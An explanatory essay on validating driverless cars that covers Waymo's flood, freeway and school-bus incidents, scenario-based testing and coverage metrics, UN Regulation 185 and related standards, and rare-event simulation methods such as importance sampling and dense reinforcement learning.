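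One way to ease the conflict is to treat the two possible mistakes differently. A car that wrongly waits at a school bus loses a minute, while one that wrongly leaves may hit a child. The car could therefore stay put unless two assistants independently agree that the bus has no active signals. If each wrongly says "No" in 1% of cases, and their mistakes are independent, both do so in one case in 10,000. The real gain would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear picture will tend to make the same mistakes. Asking two assistants would also double the number of requests, which is manageable for school buses on a normal day but would be disastrous at dark signals in a blackout.

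### Limits on operation as a remedy

Waymo's first response to floods and freeways was to keep its cars away from them. In the formula for the overall failure rate, such a limit reduces a context's exposure, p(c), but doesn't change the failure rate within it, r(c). This can be very useful because a company can do it quickly. Waymo restricted driving near likely floods on the same day as the San Antonio incident, many months sooner than it could have developed and checked new software.

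How much an operator gains by limiting where and when its cars drive depends on how well it can predict the hazard. If weather data allow Waymo to avoid 90% of the floods its cars would otherwise meet, the limit removes 90% of the risk, but a car that meets one of the remaining floods is no safer than before. School buses are easier to predict because they run along fixed routes on weekday mornings and afternoons. An operator could keep cars off those streets at those times, but passengers would lose service at some of the busiest hours. Operators can also plan around scheduled roadworks, but the only limit that covers unscheduled police traffic breaks is to stop using freeways altogether, as Waymo did in November. Nobody forecast the substation fire, so Waymo could withdraw its cars only once they were already in the way.

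Restricting the conditions in which driverless cars operate also prevents them from gathering evidence about those conditions. If the cars avoid floods, the fleet's own driving can't show whether a new version would handle them. California's freeway restriction now has the same effect. The state will lift it when Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem, but until then the company may not test driverless cars on the state's freeways. Waymo will have to make its case mainly with staged closures, simulations and drives with a person behind the wheel. Even after the cars return, a few months without incidents would not prove much, because Waymo began going back to freeways on 25 June and the incidents in the November recall began a little over three months later.

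## Scenario-based testing of driving systems

In scenario-based testing, a company writes down a traffic situation and puts the car through it on purpose. It can then test how its cars handle a school-bus stop without waiting for the fleet to meet enough of them. A scenario describes a stretch of traffic, including the road, the road users, the conditions and how they behave over time. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of practitioners at nine companies, found the method in wide use.

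A developer that stages rare events avoids most of the driving it would otherwise need to encounter them. But somebody has to choose the events, so a catalogue of scenarios leaves out those that nobody thought of, even though cars on public roads can encounter them. The catalogue also may not reflect how often each event occurs on those roads.

### From the operating limits to a test result

Testing starts from the operational design domain, because it determines which scenarios matter. A robotaxi's domain in Austin might include undivided streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, on school-day mornings, in dry weather and rain. School buses stop on such streets, so the scenario catalogue should include them.

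PEGASUS, a German research project that ended in 2019, gave engineers a systematic way to describe a domain. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, present it as a response to the impractical distances that vehicles would have to drive to prove they are safe. PEGASUS describes traffic in six layers: the road itself, fixed objects such as signs and barriers, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information such as map data. An engineer who works through these layers for a school-bus stop will have to consider weather and light, and may realize that low morning sun can make the bus's flashing signals hard to see.

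The scenarios come mainly from expert knowledge and recorded driving. Experts draw on traffic law, crash reports and standards. Recordings add cases the experts forgot and show how often each one happens, along with details such as how long buses stand with their signals on. Both sources can miss a case. Traffic law describes a driver who stops and waits. An engineer working from it would not easily guess that the software might treat a waiting car as an obstacle to the bus, as Waymo's did in autumn 2025.

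Engineers write each scenario at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes events in words. For example, a car approaches a school bus that has stopped with its signals on, waits while children board, and drives on when the signals turn off. A logical scenario turns the description into parameters, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, so a computer or a test crew can run it. The values in this table are invented.

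| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Car's approach speed | 15 to 35 mph | 30 mph |
| Car's direction | same as the bus, or oncoming | oncoming |
| Distance at which the bus comes into view | 20 to 150 m | 60 m |
| Time the signals stay on | 10 to 120 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Vehicles waiting behind the car | 0 to 5 | 1 |
| Light | daylight, low sun, dark | low sun |
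| Child crossing the street | none, before the car stops, after it stops | after it stops |

To run the concrete scenario as a test, engineers also need an expected result. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* lists this as a necessary part of a test case, along with the objective, inputs, steps and platform. In this case, the car should stop before it reaches the bus and stay there until the signals end. Some of Waymo's cars failed to do this.

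Simulation usually comes first, because it is cheap and nobody can get hurt. A computer can run thousands of versions of the school-bus stop overnight. In the simplest simulations, the driving software receives a perfect list of objects, including a school bus with its signals on. This tests whether the car waits, but not whether it can see the signals. Several people told Song and colleagues that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce.

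The testers therefore take a real car to a track and repeat a few dozen of the concrete scenarios in low sun, using a real bus and a dummy child. Then they drive on public roads with a safety driver, where they meet bus drivers who may switch the signals off and on again. According to one interviewee, another reason to test the finished car is that a model can behave differently once engineers have adapted it to run on the vehicle's own computer.

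Testers deliberately include many hard cases, so the raw failure rate across a set of tests is a poor estimate of the rate on the road unless they weight the results by how often each case occurs there. Suppose they simulate 1,000 stops, and in half of them the signals stay on for over a minute. The car leaves too early in ten of the 500 long stops and in none of the short ones, a failure rate of 1%. If only 5% of real stops last that long, the rate on the road would be 0.1%.

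### Ways to count coverage

Coverage is the share of relevant conditions that a test set contains. The simplest measure counts tags such as "school bus", "rain" or "dark". If a catalogue has 200 tags and the tests include 190 of them, tag coverage is 95%. But a single test with a parked bus showing no signals would cover the "school bus" tag.

A finer measure divides each parameter's range into intervals and counts how many the tests reach. For example, the time that the signals stay on ranges from 10 to 120 seconds, which gives eleven ten-second intervals. If the signals go off within 30 seconds in every test, coverage is two out of eleven, and the tester can see that no test included a long wait.

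Testers can also count combinations of factors, such as a long wait with another vehicle behind the car. According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, most coverage arguments are based on one factor at a time, or at most two or three together. Coverage by situation is based instead on how road users are arranged and what they are doing, such as a car cutting in ahead of another at an intersection.

The coverage figure also depends on whether the tester weights tags by exposure. If the ten missing tags together describe 0.1% of driving, weighted coverage is 99.9%, even when one of them is "flooded road". The weighted figure shows how much ordinary driving the tests represent. For rare, severe hazards, the unweighted figure and the list of missing tags are more useful.

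### How many combinations there are

Suppose a scenario has ten factors with five possible values each. That makes 5^10 combinations, or about 9.8 million.

Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests than testing every combination. Ten factors with five values each make 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125 value pairs. Each test covers 45 of them, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests. For triples, each test covers 120 of 15,000, so the minimum is 125. Ten factors need somewhat more tests than these minimums, which require that no pair or triple repeat, and that is possible only with six factors or fewer.

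By the same reasoning, n tests can cover at most n/5^t of the combinations of t values.

| Number of tests | Pairs covered, at most | Triples covered, at most | Sets of four covered, at most | Complete combinations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 20% | 4% | 0.0003% |
| 125 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0.001% |
| 625 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.006% |

Testing pairs is efficient if most failures depend on only one or two conditions. A test set that covers all pairs would catch the failure of the imagined car that crossed a line of cones to avoid a merging lorry, provided somebody had listed cones and merging lorries as factors. A set of 125 tests would probably miss a failure that depends on four conditions. Mühlenstädt and Bause note that the paper introducing the functional, logical and concrete levels already described this as an open problem, because combinatorial methods give no systematic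 way to tell how much coverage is meaningful.

If ten factors can each take five values, there are 9.8 million combinations, and a thousand computers could simulate them all in about a week at a minute per simulation. With twenty factors there are 95 trillion combinations, and the same computers would need about 180,000 years. A real street has far more than twenty things that can vary, and dividing each into five values ignores differences within a value. Developers therefore have to choose which combinations to test. Some use programs that search for scenarios in which the car fails, rather than spreading the tests evenly.

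### Tools that label scenes

A company can't count the situations in its recordings until someone has labelled them. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SCOUT* that a human annotator needs 10 to 15 minutes, while their tool, also called SCOUT, takes 7.3 seconds. The tool is a small neural network that uses features the car's perception software has already computed to mark which of 68 types of conflict a scene contains, such as a turn across another vehicle's path. The types come from a large US study of how people drive.

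Yildiz and colleagues used 90,000 short scenes from the fleet of Nuro, a US self-driving company. A mostly automated annotation program labelled 10,000 of them. The researchers trained a vision-language model on 8,000 of these, used it to label the other 80,000 scenes, and trained SCOUT to reproduce its labels. On the remaining 2,000 scenes from the annotated set, SCOUT scored 0.80 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many conflicts a program finds with how many of its reports are correct. The vision-language model, which is much slower, scored 0.84.

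A program produced most of the labels on those 2,000 scenes, although the paper treats them as human labels, so the scores largely measure agreement between programs. The scores are also averages over broad groups of conflicts, and Yildiz and colleagues give no results for the individual rare types, which developers most need to find. SCOUT found only 72% of the conflicts in which a vehicle was turning. The test also left out single-vehicle conflicts, such as running off the road, although lane and road departures account for most deaths on rural roads.

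Mühlenstädt and Bause represent each moment of traffic as a graph. Every road user is a point, and lines between the points show who is ahead, alongside or oncoming. They defined 18 common patterns by hand, including a cut-in, and used a program to search for them in the larger graphs. They compared 17,000 recorded scenes from six US cities with 2,050 scenes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

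One of the 18 defined patterns, in which a vehicle pulls out from between others at an intersection, occurred in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. A developer who relied on those simulations would rarely have tested it. Together, the patterns covered 62% of the road users in the two datasets, and the rest were in situations that matched none of them.

For those situations, the researchers trained a neural network to place similar scenes close together. A tester can then look for recorded scenes that have no simulated counterpart nearby, without specifying a pattern first. This improves on a fixed list, but the network can compare scenes only by what the graph contains, which is mainly the type and speed of each road user, lane changes, intersections and relative positions. The graph treats a school bus as an ordinary vehicle and omits both its signals and water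 on the road. Mühlenstädt and Bause show that their tool finds gaps in simulated data, but they did not test whether filling those gaps exposes failures in a driving system.

### Scenarios that nobody has described

Every coverage measure divides the number of cases tested by the number on a list that somebody wrote. Suppose a developer had tested every combination in the school-bus table and reported coverage of 100%. The table still has no row for a remote assistant's answer, which was wrong in the Austin incident. Adding a row with the values "right", "wrong" and "late" would triple the number of combinations. If all the earlier tests had assumed a right answer, coverage would drop to a third without any change to the car.

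ISO 21448, an international standard, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, for example because a sensor misreads something or a designer overlooked a situation. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or safe. Developers address known hazardous scenarios by changing the system or restricting the conditions in which it operates, then test whether the change worked. They reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios by discovering them.

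Driving into deep water on a fast road apparently went from an unknown to a known hazard for Waymo in April 2026. The school-bus regression fits the scheme less well, because an update made a known, previously safe scenario hazardous. A developer therefore has to sort its scenarios again for every new software version.

Scenario tests are much better suited to known scenarios than to unknown ones. According to the University of York, simulation and similar methods can show that a system copes with known triggering conditions but provide weaker evidence about unknown ones, so some testing with real vehicles will always be necessary. However, road tests reveal unknown scenarios only as often as those scenarios occur on the road.

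### What the standards and UN rules require

ISO 34502 describes scenario-based safety evaluation for driving systems on limited-access highways. It concentrates on scenarios that developers could reasonably foresee, in which the system should avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could prevent. It doesn't cover school-bus stops on city streets. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* includes separate coverage checks for scenarios with other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, so a shortage of cyclist scenarios is visible even when there are many car scenarios.

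Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a US standard that requires a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The standard contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. Lists written by outsiders help a team find hazards it would otherwise overlook, but UL 4600 sets no minimum level of coverage.

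In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The forum adopted identical rules in two votes because two international agreements with different members apply, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

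Under the older agreement, from 1958, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The rules for these countries are in UN Regulation 185, which is still formally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified members of it on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the European Union is expected to adopt it soon afterwards, and manufacturers would then need approval under it to sell vehicles at Level 3 or above in the EU.

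The United States belongs only to the other, looser agreement, from 1998. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to begin adopting some or all of the rules into national law, but may decline if it gives a written reason. Waymo's American fleet therefore doesn't have to meet the UN rules unless US regulators adopt them. China is drafting a national regulation with more detailed provisions, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

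Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs of Regulation 185 on coverage. A manufacturer must describe how it finds and selects scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures. It must state the method, metrics and targets it uses to decide that coverage of the operational design domain is reasonable. Assessors judge the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests. They can reject a safety case whose tests lack "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", including conditions at and beyond the domain's boundaries.

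For the school-bus scenario, a manufacturer would have to explain which parameters it varied, how finely, and what share of the resulting cases it aimed to test. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors vary test conditions to check that the manufacturer's evidence is representative. An assessor could, for instance, keep the bus's signals on longer than the manufacturer did.

The regulation combines three kinds of test, including road testing, so Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, goes too far in claiming that miles driven no longer count as evidence. Foretellix is right that a count of miles or simulations will not be enough, but the regulation leaves the choice of metric and target to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety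 case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

A manufacturer can therefore get a high coverage score by using coarse intervals. If it divides how long the bus's signals stay on into under and over a minute, two tests give full coverage. With ten-second intervals, the same two tests cover 18%. A motorway lorry and a city robotaxi need different intervals, which is a good reason not to fix them in law, but much then depends on the assessor. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), encourages manufacturers to justify how many scenarios they chose. The revised text no longer mentions statistical methods for choosing the sample size.

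### Deciding when to stop

The companies that will have to set targets for scenario coverage do not seem to have a settled way of doing so. None of the nine practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed reported an established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient. They described combining several criteria, including requirements written before the tests, coverage figures, success rates and mileage targets for each stage of a release. Two said they rely partly on experience when it is unclear whether coverage is sufficient, and two said that time and resources influence how much testing they do.

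Nine interviews are too few to show how common these practices are, and the researchers found seven of the interviewees through their own contacts. The interviewees worked in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium, but none was based in the United States, so the study leaves open whether Waymo or Aurora has a better method. Still, most of the nine worked for very large companies, and at least one of them would probably have known of an accepted industry method if one existed.

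*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) found the same uncertainty within a single car company. Four practitioners there proposed 12 questions about testing, half of them about how to define, measure or demonstrate completeness. Five practitioners then rated the questions from 1 to 5. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.4 each, were how the design of a driving system affects testing and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. An end-to-end system uses learned software to turn sensor data into driving without the usual separate stages.

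The researchers searched 1,389 papers for answers and selected 17, which they presented to 21 practitioners. Sixteen of the papers proposed ways to generate difficult scenarios, and only one dealt with completeness. That count overstates the shortage of work on completeness, because the researchers excluded papers that were not explicitly about end-to-end systems, which left out most general work on coverage. But a company can follow all sixteen papers on generating scenarios, fill its catalogue with thousands of difficult ones, and still not know what share of the dangerous scenarios it has. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) makes the broader complaint that there is currently no basis for judging how much the different approaches contribute to a sound safety assessment.

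Each scenario also takes more work to test with an end-to-end system. With a conventional system, the simulator can supply a list of objects without simulating the cameras. An end-to-end system needs realistic sensor data for every run, so testing the school-bus stop requires simulating the flashing lights, the sun behind them and the reflections on a wet road. Each of these adds parameters to the logical scenario, and someone has to choose their ranges.

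## Finding rare failures in simulation

Rare-event simulation is meant to estimate how often a car will fail on the road, which a catalogue of difficult scenarios does not do. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates the probability that a car in ordinary traffic comes dangerously close to a collision. It favors this approach over proving that a car always drives correctly, because "correct" is so hard to define. For example, a car might be right to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it.

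### Why plain random simulation is slow

In plain Monte Carlo simulation, a program draws traffic situations at random, as often as they occur on real roads, and counts the runs that end in a crash. Suppose the true probability of a crash per run is P. After n runs, the estimate has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/n). Dividing by P gives the relative error, which for small P is about

1/√(nP).

Since nP is the expected number of crashes, a tester needs about 100 crashes for a relative error of 10%, however rare crashes are. If P is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. At a minute per run, a thousand computers would need about ten weeks, and testing the next software release would take another ten. Greater precision requires even more runs. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that an error of 1% takes 10 million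 runs even when P is as high as one in 1,000.

### Importance sampling

Nearly all simulated runs of ordinary traffic are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary traffic. The tester draws situations from another distribution, q(x), under which failures are common, and weights each failure by p(x)/q(x). The estimate of P, the probability of failure in ordinary traffic, is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

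In an invented example, a car follows a lead vehicle that brakes very hard in one of every 100,000 runs in ordinary traffic. The car hits the lead vehicle in one out of ten of those hard-braking runs, so P is one in a million. The tester makes the lead vehicle brake hard in half the runs and draws the other half from ordinary traffic.

| Lead vehicle | Share of ordinary traffic, p | Share of test runs, q | Weight, p/q |
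|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes very hard | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |
| Does anything else | almost 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

In 10,000 runs, the lead vehicle brakes hard about 5,000 times and the car crashes about 500 times. The weights of the crashed runs add up to 500 × 0.00002, or 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives an estimated crash probability of one in a million. The relative error is about 4%. Plain simulation would need over 500 million runs to be as precise.

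The best possible q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in real traffic, and the estimate would have no random error. But constructing that q requires already knowing P, as *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) points out. In practice, testers have to guess where the failures are or search for them first.

### A confident wrong answer

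Suppose the car has a second weakness that nobody knows about. In one run out of 100,000, the lead vehicle slows so gently that the software detects the slowing too late, and the car again crashes in one in ten of those runs. The true P is now two in a million.

Only about 5,000 of the tester's 10,000 runs come from ordinary traffic, so the chance of seeing a crash of the second kind is about one in 200. In the other 199 cases, the tester reports a rate of one in a million with an error of 4%, when the true rate is twice that, and nothing in the results shows the mistake. In the remaining case, a single crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 200 in a million, a hundred times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average estimate over many repetitions of the test would be correct, but a developer normally runs the test once.

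Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this can happen and demonstrate it on a problem with two separate regions of failure. A simple automatic method for choosing q found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50% too low, though its reported error was mostly under 5%.

They address this by estimating an upper limit on the failure probability. A neural network learns a region certain to contain every failure, and importance sampling then measures the probability of that region. They tested this on a car following a human driver who changes acceleration every four seconds for a minute. Plain simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. They calculated that checking whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million would take about 400 seconds with their method and 3.7 months with plain simulation.

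The guarantee holds only if every situation more extreme than one that causes a failure also causes a failure. This assumption is reasonable for hard braking, but the invented car above violates it, because it crashes when the lead vehicle slows gently and would have detected firmer braking. Learned software can easily have weaknesses of this kind.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give a limit that does not need this assumption. They first train a model to predict where failures lie, choosing new tests mainly near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. They then draw a share α of the runs from the predicted failure region and the rest from ordinary conditions. No weight can therefore exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 in the braking example. With N runs, average weighted failure Z, variance V and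 a chance β of being wrong, P is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / [3(N − 1)(1 − α)].

One of their tests simulates a car braking behind another. The starting distances and speeds should be safe if the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car brakes at only 3. The true failure rate, from 100 million plain runs, was 0.845%. Their limit approached this rate much faster than the standard limit did. In a second test, with a drone, the model missed some failures, but the limit was still valid. With a million runs, their limit was 1.38% and the limit from plain simulation was 1.43%, for a true rate of about 1.37%.

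Both failure rates are around 1%, and the formula is much less helpful for rarer events. In the invented braking example, with 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 1,700 in a million. Reducing it to two in a million would take 8.6 million runs. The last term allows for failures that the tester's q may have missed, and ruling those out takes nearly as many runs as plain simulation. Importance sampling saves the most work when the tester has good reason to believe the search has found every important kind of failure.

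### Subset simulation

*On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) describes subset simulation, which approaches a rare failure in stages. A program runs, say, 1,000 ordinary situations, ranks them by how close they came to a crash and keeps the closest 100. It makes small random changes to these to generate 900 more, accepting a change only if the new run is at least as close to a crash as the cut-off. It repeats the process with the new set of 1,000 until a good share of the runs are crashes.

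Each stage keeps a tenth of the runs, so the probability of reaching the next level is 0.1. If the program moves up five levels and a tenth of the runs in the final set are crashes, P is 0.1⁵ × 0.1, or one in a million, after only 5,500 runs. The estimate is less precise than it would be if the runs at these levels were independent, because many of the situations are slight variations on one another.

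The tester must choose a measure of how close the system came to failure, such as the time left before a collision or the fraction of the car's braking capacity needed to avoid one. Åsljung tried several on an adaptive cruise control system in scenarios where another vehicle cuts in. All gave estimates fairly close to the true failure rate, and those based on the point where a crash becomes unavoidable were slightly more accurate. But a measure that predicted collisions by assuming constant acceleration gave four times as many failures as one calculated afterwards from what actually happened, so the definition of failure can affect the result more than sampling error does.

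A poor measure can also hide a kind of failure. If the program ranks runs by how hard the car has to brake, it may discard runs with gentle slowing in the first stage because they initially look harmless. In Arief and colleagues' problem with two failure regions, a closely related method gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) applied it to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts them to increase a numerical reward. In this search, the actions control the system's surroundings, and the reward is higher when likely events lead to a failure.

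Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied adaptive stress testing to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their program controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's sensor readings. It was penalised slightly at each step for unlikely behaviour and very heavily if the run ended without a collision. The driving software ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, and the search found collisions that resulted from this.

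A developer can fix such a weakness without knowing how often it occurs. Lee also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. Developers could use it to compare successive software releases and look for regressions like the one that made Waymo's cars drive away from school buses too early, as long as the simulator included the bus and the rules for yielding.

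But the search does not give a failure rate. P is the total probability of every path to failure, and the search returns only one path or a few. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a billion, P is one in a billion if that is the only path and one in a million if there are a thousand equally likely paths. The share of search runs that end in a crash does not estimate P either, because the search is designed to cause crashes. Which path is most likely also depends on how pedestrians are assumed to behave. In Koren and colleagues' model, they walk at a steady pace on average and do not react to the car.

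The search can also miss many kinds of failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that it tends to produce crashes that no driver could avoid and to repeat the same types. They found a wider range when they added knowledge about driving to the reward. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, also note that methods based on reinforcement learning keep finding the same failures. Many crashes from such a search may therefore come from a single defect.

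### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan used reinforcement learning to estimate a crash rate (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). They trained a neural network to choose the proposal distribution q for importance sampling in traffic.

Importance sampling is difficult in traffic because a run contains many decisions by many vehicles. A run's weight is the product of p/q over all these decisions, so it can vary enormously. If each altered decision multiplied the variance by 1.1, a hundred would multiply it by almost 14,000. Feng and colleagues therefore let nearly all the vehicles behave as in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the vehicle that poses the greatest danger to the car makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability set by the network.

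The network's reward depends on the variance of the final estimate, so the network learns to provoke crashes in proportions that make the estimate precise. It trains only on moments when another vehicle's action could affect the chance of a crash, which avoids the noise behind the curse of rarity. In a related task, where the aim was only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the steps learned nothing useful.

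Feng and colleagues also found that if the network gathers its own training data, it can learn to avoid crashes that are hard to evaluate, which makes the estimated crash rate too low. They prevented this by collecting the data with a fixed rule that made a hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time.

The table gives the number of tests needed for a margin of error of 30%.

| Setting | Plain testing | Dense reinforcement learning | Speed-up |
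|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | about 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | about 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

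To check the method, the researchers ran the two-lane highway simulation 234 million times with ordinary traffic. The crash rate was 1.58 in ten million. With the trained traffic, it was about 20,000 times higher. After weighting, the overall crash rate and the rates for different types and severities of crash matched those from ordinary traffic within the margin of error.

This is a much better check than most methods get, but 234 million runs at that rate contain only about 37 crashes. A kind of crash that made up a tenth of them would occur about four times, and the method could miss it without the totals clearly differing.

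The results from the test tracks are weaker evidence. A real Lincoln drove there among virtual vehicles. The researchers simplified the traffic model because the full one would have needed around 10,000 laps, and they could not check the result because that would have taken 21 million laps. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the test covered its decisions and control but not its ability to detect other traffic.

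The study covers mainly two of the six layers that PEGASUS uses to describe a scenario: moving objects and the shape of the road. Feng and colleagues suggest adding weather and other conditions by collecting more data. Until someone does so, the speed-up applies to dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles, and a developer can't assume a similar speed-up for floods or roadworks.

### Generated traffic and learned world models

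Much of the work since then has tried to make simulations more varied and realistic. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to control other road users in scenes based on real recordings. Each road user follows a written instruction and reacts to what the self-driving car does. Leading driving planners could not consistently complete these scenarios safely. The method is useful for finding failures, but nobody knows how often real drivers behave as each instruction describes, so there is no p(x) to weight the results by.

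Other researchers replace the hand-built simulator with a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict how a scene will change. In *HorizonDrive* (2026), a planner receives the latest generated image and chooses a path, and the world model generates the next image from that path. An error in one image can carry over into the next, but *HorizonDrive* shows sequences in which the lanes and other vehicles remain coherent over a long drive.

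Carmakers have begun to use such models too. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's driving software can drive inside video the model generates. The model produces matching views from seven cameras for up to 45 seconds, so the video would end before the signals went off in the 75-second school-bus scenario described earlier. It scored well against similar models on the realism of its video. Testing a system that drives from camera images requires realistic video, but realism does not show that a car that crashes in the video would crash on the road.

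World models can also create training examples. *M4World* (2026) describes a model trained on ordinary driving and adapted with a few clips of a truck carrying trees. The model then generated more scenes with such trucks from text and pictures, and training a detector on these scenes helped it find more of the trucks without making it worse at detecting ordinary objects. This is a promising way to fill a known gap, but the engineers had to know about the truck first, and the number of trucks they generate doesn't indicate how common such trucks are on the road.

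### What the simulator leaves out

Running more simulations reduces the random error in an estimate but does not correct errors in the simulator. Liu and Feng warn that simulator errors can make a car look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

Other road users are a common source of error in simulation. Popular simulators mostly control them with simple rules or replay recorded movements, according to Rahmani and colleagues. A replayed driver can't react, so if the car under test brakes earlier than the car in the recording, the vehicle behind may drive into it. Simple rules can have the opposite effect. Feng and colleagues had to replace the standard drivers in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, because its designers had made them incapable of crashing.

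Even with realistic drivers, the result depends on p(x), which testers have to estimate from real traffic. In the braking example, measuring the frequency of hard braking to within 10% takes about 100 observed cases, or ten million ordinary episodes of following another vehicle. Observing 100 crashes would take ten times as many episodes. The main advantage of simulation is that testers can measure the conditions that contribute to a crash, which are less rare than the crash itself, and simulate them in combination.

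The conditions that combine to cause a rare failure may not be independent. If it rains one hour in ten and the power fails one hour in a thousand, a simulator that draws the two separately will combine them once in 10,000 hours on average. If half of all power cuts happen in the rain, they actually coincide once in 2,000 hours.

Testers can at least check how much such assumptions matter without new runs, because they calculate the weights afterwards and can apply a different p(x) to the same results. If hard braking is three times as common in another city, the estimate in the first braking example rises from one to three in a million. The assurance company DNV, where one of Dietrich's co-authors works, says in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the guarantee is conditional on both the simulator and the assumed operating conditions. A developer could report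 a range of estimates to show how much the result depends on those operating conditions.

Reweighting can't add a context that the simulator lacks. If nobody has modeled standing water, no run will include a flood, whatever q the tester chooses. A world model trained on very few floods may generate one that looks convincing but in which the water's appearance doesn't reliably indicate its depth. Realistic images aren't always necessary, though. The Waymo car in San Antonio detected the water, so even a basic simulator that gave the planner a flooded lane as input might have exposed the mistake.

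## Estimating what has not been seen

Simulators and scenario catalogues contain only the hazards that somebody has modelled or listed. Statisticians can use how often the rarest known hazards have occurred to estimate how many are missing. If a fleet has met most kinds of unusual situation only once, there are probably many more it has not met, whereas few probably remain if it has met nearly every kind many times.

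### Missing mass

The missing mass is the probability that the next encounter is of a kind not yet seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the problem at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Their estimate needs only two numbers, the count of kinds seen exactly once, N1, and the count of all encounters, n:

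missing mass ≈ N1 / n.

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual encounters, and 120 kinds appear in the log exactly once. The chance that the next unusual encounter is of a new kind is about 120/10,000, or 1.2%.

This works because an encounter removed from the log is new to the other 9,999 only if the fleet saw its kind exactly once. Removing each encounter in turn gives 120 such cases out of 10,000, or 1.2%. The method has a small bias, which falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of encounters, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017). Random error matters more. If 60 kinds appear twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of 0.9% to 1.5%.

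The estimate can distinguish a heavy tail from a light one early. In the earlier invented example, two fleets each meet something unusual every 1,000 miles, but one faces 100 kinds of unusual event and the other ten million. After a million miles, each has logged about 1,000 encounters. The first fleet has almost certainly seen no kind exactly once, so its estimated missing mass is zero. The second has seen nearly every kind in its log exactly once, so its estimate is close to 100%.

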